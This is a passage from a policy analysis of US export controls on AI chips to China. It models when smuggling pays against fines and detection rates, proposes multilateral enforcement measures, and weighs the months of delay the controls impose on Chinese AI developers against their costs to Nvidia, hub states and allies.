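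The maximum penalties are severe. Conspiring to violate American export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiring to smuggle carries up to five. BIS can also impose an administrative fine of up to twice the value of the transaction without a criminal trial, but only on someone it has identified who has something to lose in the United States.

### When diversion pays

A simple model shows how these penalties interact with the chance of getting caught. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for 1 and can resell it for 1 + m, where m is the margin. With probability p, the authorities catch the shipment. The smuggler then loses the server and pays a fine of F times its value. The expected profit is

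(1 − p)m − p(1 + F)

Diversion pays as long as this is positive, which means as long as

p < m ÷ (1 + m + F)

If a smuggler earns a 50% margin and loses only the goods when caught, diversion is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. Adding a fine of four times the goods' value lowers this threshold to 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or 9%. The next table gives the break-even probability for other margins.

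| Margin | Goods lost, no fine | Fine of twice the value | Fine of four times the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| 150% | 60% | 33% | 23% |
| 300% | 75% | 50% | 38% |

The first two margins correspond roughly to Chinese prices for AI servers in 2025, and the last two to the range in early December 2026. Penalties that would have deterred a smuggler in 2025 may therefore be too weak now. If the authorities caught a quarter of all shipments, a fine of half the goods' value would be enough to deter smuggling at a 50% margin, but the fine would have to be three and a half times the value at a 150% margin and eight times at 300%. Successful prosecutions can weaken deterrence by making the goods scarcer, which raises margins.

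Epoch AI assumed that a quarter of diversion has come to light, but journalists or prosecutors often learn of a shipment after the buyer has paid, when it is too late to seize the chips before the sale. The smuggler then keeps the margin and risks only the fine, so diversion is profitable while the margin, m, exceeds the expected fine, pF. At a 50% margin and a fine of twice the chips' value, the break-even probability of being caught rises from 14% with seizure to 25% without it. At a 300% margin, the same fine would not deter even a smuggler who was certain to be caught, unless a court also confiscated the proceeds.

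The model also assumes that the smuggler can pay the fine. A trading company with no assets can close instead. If the authorities collect only a tenth of a fourfold fine, the break-even probability at a 50% margin rises from 9% to 26%. Prison sentences strengthen deterrence because a broker cannot pass them on to a bankrupt company, but they mainly deter people whom the police can arrest.

Smugglers must pay for freight, intermediaries and concealment, which reduces their margin, and a cautious trader may avoid even a profitable gamble. Repeated shipments raise the risk further. If each has only a 5% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of 20 is caught is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and its records may lead investigators to the others. By then, however, the organisers may have earned enough to accept being caught.

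Raising the chance of detection is probably more useful than raising the maximum fine. Detection can stop a delivery, whereas a larger fine does nothing if the authorities cannot find the smuggler or collect the money.

### What an agreement could add

Members could first promise to give each other legal assistance by a set deadline. Many existing treaties allow a government to refuse help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. An agreement could remove that obstacle by requiring every member to criminalise misstating the end user of an AI chip or re-exporting one without permission. Singapore would then be enforcing its own statute, based on a rule it had helped to write. Prosecutors could still withhold evidence if sharing it would endanger an investigation, but they would have to say so within, for example, 60 days and set a date to reconsider. Singapore waited seven months before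 it closed its case against Huang.

A shared blacklist would stop a company that was refused chips in one producing state from ordering them in another. The evidence for a listing is often thin at first, so any one member could be allowed to suspend sales to a company for 90 days, while a permanent listing would require the other members' consent. This would also limit the damage when one government delays a listing for diplomatic reasons, since another could impose the suspension. The list should cover owners and directors as well as companies, because people whose company is listed can cheaply set up a new one. Firms listed wrongly would need a way to appeal.

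Joint inspections would combine powers that no single government has. The United States has the export records, and Malaysian or Indonesian police can enter a building without its owner's consent. An American officer with a list of serial numbers and a local officer with a search warrant would have to arrive unannounced, but they could find out in a day whether the chips were there. The two governments might otherwise discuss that question for months.

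Suppliers are easier to punish than trading companies because, like Toshiba in the 1980s, they have assets and want to keep selling. Members could go further than current American law and fine a supplier that failed to carry out specified checks, whether or not it knew about the diversion. Making suppliers liable for everything a customer later does would go too far, since they might refuse every small or new buyer. A deposit would be less drastic. The buyer would pay a share of the price into an account and lose it if it could not produce the chips at an inspection. The authorities would then already have the money if someone closed the company.

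Members also need a way to respond to a government that tolerates diversion. They could begin with a formal request for information, followed by a joint inspection. If the government refused both, members could require licences for its unvetted buyers, and only after that stop supplying new data centres. Each step should depend on what the government does rather than on how many chips leak, because otherwise an honest but busy hub would fare worse than a small country that ignores diversion. Singapore opened its own investigation and admitted American inspectors but still became subject to a licence requirement in November 2026, which gives other hubs little reason to do the same. The same test would have to apply to producing states, including the United States when it does not answer a partner's requests for evidence.

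## Deciding whether the controls are worth their cost

Chip controls impose yearly costs on the states that adopt them, and in return they delay barred buyers' access to computing power. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, found no systematic evidence on how American export controls balance economic losses against security gains. Researchers have measured parts of that balance, and simple arithmetic can roughly estimate some others.

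### From denied chips to months of delay

Suppose that a country's stock of AI chips would triple every year without controls, and that the controls leave it with a third of the chips it would have had. It then needs a year of growth to reach the level it would otherwise have reached today. In general, if the controls leave a share *s* of the stock, and the stock grows by a factor *g* each year,

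delay in years = ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln *g*

With *s* = 1/3 and *g* = 3, the delay is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1 year. If diversion, licensed sales and domestic production raise the share to one half, the delay falls to ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 0.63 years. The table gives the delay in months for other values.

| Share of chips left | Stock doubles each year | Stock triples | Stock grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 24 | 15 | 10 |
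| 1/3 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The faster the stock of chips grows, the less time a barred country needs to make up for the missing chips. The delay also lasts only as long as the controls do, so the states imposing them pay every year to keep that country the same number of months behind.

Better software shortens the wait further if the buyer is aiming at a fixed capability, such as a particular military system. If the stock of chips triples every year and each chip's useful work doubles, effective computing power grows sixfold a year, and a buyer left with a third of its chips is delayed by seven months instead of twelve. But the buyer gets no closer to the leaders if they use the same techniques.

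Licence applications give a rough way to apply the formula to China. According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips there between December 2025 and May 2026. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have had all of these on top of the 1.82 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were in China at the end of 2025. If each chip in the applications counts as one H100, the total would be 5.22 million. If the stock triples each year, the delays are as follows.

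| Chips in China | H100-equivalents | Share of 5.22 million | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China by the end of 2025 | 1.16 million | 22% | 16.5 months |
| The same plus diverted chips | 1.82 million | 35% | 11.5 months |
| The same plus all chips approved by May 2026 | 2.70 million | 52% | 7 months |

Diversion removes about five months of delay in this example, and full delivery of the approved chips would remove more than four additional months. The baseline is uncertain because companies may ask for more chips than they expect to get, which would make the true delays shorter. But without controls they could have bought heavily from 2022 onwards, which would make the delays longer. The table also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

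The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, tentatively estimated that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. A company with a fixed budget could then buy 63% (1 ÷ 1.6) as much computing power as it could without them. If the stock of computing power triples every year, that shortfall amounts to a delay of about five months.

### How far shortages hold Chinese developers back

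In 2025 the controls seemed to have little effect on the quality of Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that they had not seriously slowed the models' improvement. It also cited press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, partly because state-owned companies had managed their data centres badly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that comparing models overlooked America's larger advantage in total computing power.

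The shortage was more visible when companies had to serve users. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips rather than money.

Chinese models did not catch up in 2025. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best ones were still several months or more behind. He attributed the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, to export controls and limited capital. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months.

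The November 2026 rule on renting has produced the most specific evidence so far. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that the Beijing company Moonshot prefers to rent its computing power abroad. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person familiar with its operations expected the next flagship model around mid-2027, and said the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all foreign computing power, because it could not find enough in China. Larger companies are also affected. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent said in November its next model would be late, and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028.

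Not all of these delays come from chip controls. Moonshot's rival Z.AI missed a November release date for its GLM-5.5 model, but the rule took effect only on the 19th. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed new safeguards against distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says these safeguards mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on rented chips affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities.

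Developers can also offset part of a chip shortage by making their models more efficient. Z.AI released a smaller model in November with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may even speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently. The AI Futures Project doubts that efficiency gains can close the gap, because the techniques spread quickly between companies and countries, and researchers need computing power to discover and test new ones.

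A national advantage in chips also overstates the lead of any one company. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, but forecast that China would lag by only three to six months. American chips are divided among many companies, and the project assumed that China would concentrate two thirds of its chips in a single programme. Controls that halve China's total might therefore have little effect on its best model if the government gives one developer most of the remaining chips.

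The controls will affect most Chinese companies that use AI less than those that develop it. The founder of an education company told AFP that few application developers train their own models, and that even those that do don't need very powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Many narrow military systems probably don't need them either, so the controls would be a poor way to stop those systems.

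### What the time is for

The United States has given more than one reason for wanting a delay. The 2022 controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. A lead of several months could help defenders, but only if they used better models to find and repair weaknesses first.

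Others would use the time to make advanced AI safer. A developer can spend six months on testing and stay ahead if its lead is a year, but not if it is a month. President Trump has ruled out slowing American development, so the government has no plan to use the lead in this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects to giving up safety rules for an advantage that lasts only months.

The United States could also bargain with the controls, offering China more chips in return for inspections. The AI Futures Project, which worries most about AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would prefer that the two countries stop racing and agree on how to develop AI responsibly. So far, the United States has kept its national-security controls out of trade talks, and Trump and Xi's November promise to keep humans involved in military decisions did not depend on chips.

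The value of a delay depends heavily on when AI becomes decisive. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still depend on foreign chips. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s. It estimates that China could make large numbers of its own chips by early in that decade if enforcement stayed mediocre. A government that expects AI to become decisive before then should restrict sales now. A government that expects slower change might prefer to keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips for longer.

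### What American companies lose

Crosignani and colleagues give the most careful estimate of the losses. They collected every Chinese organisation that BIS had put on its main control lists and used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. They then compared the suppliers' share prices, from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after, with what general market movements would predict. The data cover 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

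The suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than predicted, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. Revenue, profits and employment also declined compared with those of similar exporters, and banks tightened their lending. Spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

Many suppliers went further than the law required. They were 50 to 75% more likely than comparable companies to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they formed 60 to 68% fewer new relationships with such customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers may have feared that these customers would resell to listed companies or be listed themselves. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

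The $130 billion is a fall in share value, so it reflects investors' expectations rather than an annual cost. Most of it comes from rules against named companies, because the first controls on AI chips arrived at the very end of the sample. The researchers work at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, not in the chip industry. They present the findings as preliminary and do not estimate the value of the security gained.

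Estimates of lost sales usually come from organisations closer to the industry. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank with technology companies among its donors, estimated that broad controls on emerging technologies could reduce American companies' exports by $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years and eliminate 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. ITIF was warning against rules that did not yet exist, and AI chips were then a small business.

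The investment bank Jefferies forecast in November 2026 that the new rule alone could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10 to 14% of this revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. The forecasts differ mainly on whether Nvidia can find other buyers. Kress has a reason to reassure investors, but her forecast is plausible while the backlog lasts. If demand weakens, the loss of customers will start to reduce Nvidia's revenue.

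Nvidia kept about 56% of its revenue as profit in the quarter to October 2026, so Jefferies' middle figure of $53 billion in revenue corresponds to roughly $30 billion a year in profit. If the rule kept Chinese developers three months further behind, it would cost Nvidia's shareholders about $10 billion a year for each month of delay, or nothing if Kress is right.

Better enforcement is much cheaper than new restrictions on sales. The AI Futures Project cites a CNAS recommendation to spend $12 million on a chip registry and random inspections and $45 million on modernising enforcement at BIS. Even if this $57 million recovered only a week of the five months lost to diversion in the earlier example, it would cost far less per month gained than new sales restrictions would under Jefferies' forecast. Companies also have to pay for customer checks and legal advice, but Crosignani and colleagues'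 finding on unlisted customers suggests that they lose more from the business they turn away out of caution.

When parts are scarce, exports can also reduce domestic supply. The House Select Committee on China (2026) argued in January that the H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as some of Nvidia's best chips. Memory was in short supply, so each H200 sold to China used memory that could have gone into a chip for an American customer.

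### Costs to hub states and Chinese retaliation

The main cost of the controls to hub states is lost or delayed investment. Thailand attracted $9 billion in data-centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025 and Malaysia $4 billion, according to United Nations figures in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that he expected new projects to be delayed by months, because lenders wait when an operator cannot say when its chips will arrive. Some Malaysian projects had stopped before the November rule.

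Companies in these countries can still rent from American cloud providers, so Hendrichs expects the rule to damage the countries' prospects as data centre locations more than their access to AI. American providers may pick up some of the lost business, which makes the rule look protectionist, whatever its purpose. Analysts told CNA that Indonesia and Thailand could also benefit if they strengthened their own export controls and became more attractive to investors. That benefit is uncertain, though, and would come later than the harm.

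China can retaliate by reimposing its suspended export controls on minerals. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China should negotiate and hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls, which would break the trade truce. In the November talks, the two governments also failed to announce when they would start cutting tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, though nobody has shown that the chip rule was the reason.

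Retaliation is difficult to include in an estimate of the controls' cost because much of it is threatened but never happens. A threat can still do harm if the United States delays a blacklisting or approves a chip sale to prevent retaliation. The harm can also fall unevenly. A Chinese ban on mineral exports would hurt carmakers and defence companies that never sold a chip to China, and China could single out one member of an alliance to discourage the others.

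### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Companies that cannot buy foreign chips have a reason to buy and improve domestic ones. The founder of the research firm iiMedia told AFP that the new restrictions could be "an accelerator" for Chinese alternatives, and executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect developers to rely more on those alternatives. According to The Cipher Brief, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency.

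Research on earlier controls also suggests that they can encourage domestic industry in China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a study of American controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 that found affected Chinese companies produced more high-quality innovations. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. New patents and suppliers give the industry a start, though they don't amount to a competitive AI chip.

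China would have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already sought it and restricted foreign companies' sales as Chinese companies improved. The controls can therefore be responsible only for the extra effort they cause.

AI Frontiers argues that controls on chipmaking machines have slowed China's chip industry by much more than that. Without them, SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2019 and could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. A ban on chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, so a government that bans chips should also restrict the machines those manufacturers need to meet the extra demand.

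### Chips approved, ordered and delivered

In December 2025 the United States began to license chip exports to China, the country it was trying to delay. BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips in the applications, about a quarter. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all recorded as "not shipped".

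More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious national security review. Alibaba and Tencent have large civilian businesses, but American officials can hardly check how the chips are used after delivery.

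In May about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy H200s, but none had received any. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports". *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China between August and October, then stopped shipments in November without giving a reason.

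The Chinese government was the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. China had let several large internet companies import about 10,000 each, but did not want to become more dependent on American technology. The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If an H200 costs at least $20,000, as an H100 does, sales of $2.4 billion cover at most 120,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded the rest in other quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the sources may be wrong.

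Chinese companies want the chips, but their government will not let them import large numbers. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Bessent's remark about a "paucity of orders" is therefore misleading if it suggests a lack of demand. As long as Beijing restricts imports, part of China's delay comes from its own policy, and it could end that part within days. The 600,000 chips alone would increase the computing power inside China by a third from its level at the end of 2025.

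Banning weak chips gives up much more revenue for each unit of computing power denied than banning strong ones. Epoch AI estimates that China imported nearly $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20s, with a combined speed of about 220,000 H100s. Nvidia thus earned around $80,000 per H100-equivalent, several times what it charges for an H100. This figure overstates the case for allowing these sales, because it doesn't account for the H20's fast memory.

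### Nvidia's argument and the reply

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argued that the company should sell to China because a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has to persuade them to switch. Sales also pay for Nvidia's research. Kessler similarly said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Trump administration also says that the licensed chips are generations behind the newest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

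The argument about dependence is the strongest, because Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. But it holds only if Beijing lets them stay dependent. In 2026 Chinese officials refused most of the chips and wanted companies to use domestic processors for answering users' requests. The financial argument is weak for now. Licensed sales to China were 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October, and the company was earning $65 billion in profit, so it did not need those sales to fund research.

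Supporters of the controls argue that China cannot replace the chips it is denied. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, forecast that Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, close to Epoch AI's forecast, even under assumptions CFR considered very aggressive. It assumed, for example, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later concluded that Huawei had made about that many, so Chinese production grew much faster than CFR thought likely, but CFR's calculation had already allowed for this. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that training a leading model took about 25,000 chips in 2023 and could take millions by 2030, so a shortage that seems bearable today may become decisive.

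Huang has also claimed that China is "very, very close" behind in chips. If that were true, the controls would soon achieve little, but so would sales meant to keep Chinese companies dependent, so his two claims are hard to reconcile. If China is many years behind, as Bessent thinks, it has few alternatives and the controls have more effect. The case for selling is strongest between these extremes, when Chinese chips are nearly good enough and a few more years of American competition might stop them from getting there.

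### When controls pay

Controls are worth their cost only under certain conditions, and in December 2026 some of them hold.

| Condition | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The barred buyer cannot get comparable chips elsewhere | holds for the most powerful chips |
| Diversion is small beside what the controls deny | doubtful |
| Home production replaces foreign chips slowly | holds for now |
| Governments have a use for the time gained | stated, but few plans |
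| Members share the costs | does not hold |
| The rules have a review date | does not hold for the main chip controls |

Foreign availability is the first thing to check, because banning goods that others also sell only shifts the sale to another supplier. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers outside the United States that American controls did not affect increased their revenue after their Chinese customers were added to U.S. export control lists. No such supplier exists today for the most powerful AI chips, but Huawei already offers a partial substitute for weaker ones, so banning those achieves less.

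Whether diversion is small depends on the comparison. BIS left about 2.5 million of the chips in the applications unapproved in six months, or 5 million a year at that rate. Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 diverted H100-equivalents in 2025 is about a tenth of that. But diversion matters more when the buyer has few other chips. It made up about a third of the computing power in China, where other supply was low, and it removed almost a third of the delay in the earlier example.

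Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs at close to the leading developers' performance. Z.AI and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to make this possible. If they succeed, Chinese developers could train their models on domestic chips instead of renting American ones, while failure would show that the controls still have a strong effect.

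A review would be more useful if members agreed in advance what evidence would change their minds. Every year, they could estimate how many chips the barred buyer has, how far its models lag and what the controls have cost each member. A rule could lapse if comparable chips became available elsewhere, or if the lag stayed below three months for two years. America's main controls on AI chips have no end date, but two bills before Congress include parts of this approach. The MATCH Act would expire after five years, and the Chip Security Act would require reports.

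Chipmaking machines provide the best evidence that joint controls can succeed where unilateral ones fail. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of listed Chinese companies that responded to US restrictions on American technology by buying more lithography machines from ASML. The later restrictions by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had gaps, but AI Frontiers credits controls on machines with making China a marginal producer of AI chips.

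Joint controls would do less to stop buyers from getting finished chips from other countries, because American law already covers nearly all of those chips. They would help more with diversion, because members could carry out inspections and prosecutions locally. They would also help more with costs if members compensated those that lose the most. China would find it harder to punish one government for a decision made by ten, though it could respond by banning mineral exports to all ten.

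Joint controls would still fail if one member licensed sales on its own. Suppose Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands gave up Chinese customers, and the United States then approved the sale of another 879,000 chips to China. If all those chips arrived, they would shorten the delay in the earlier example by more than four months, while the other members kept losing sales. Members would therefore have to agree on a single quota for licensed exports to the barred buyer, and the United States would have to count its approvals against that quota.
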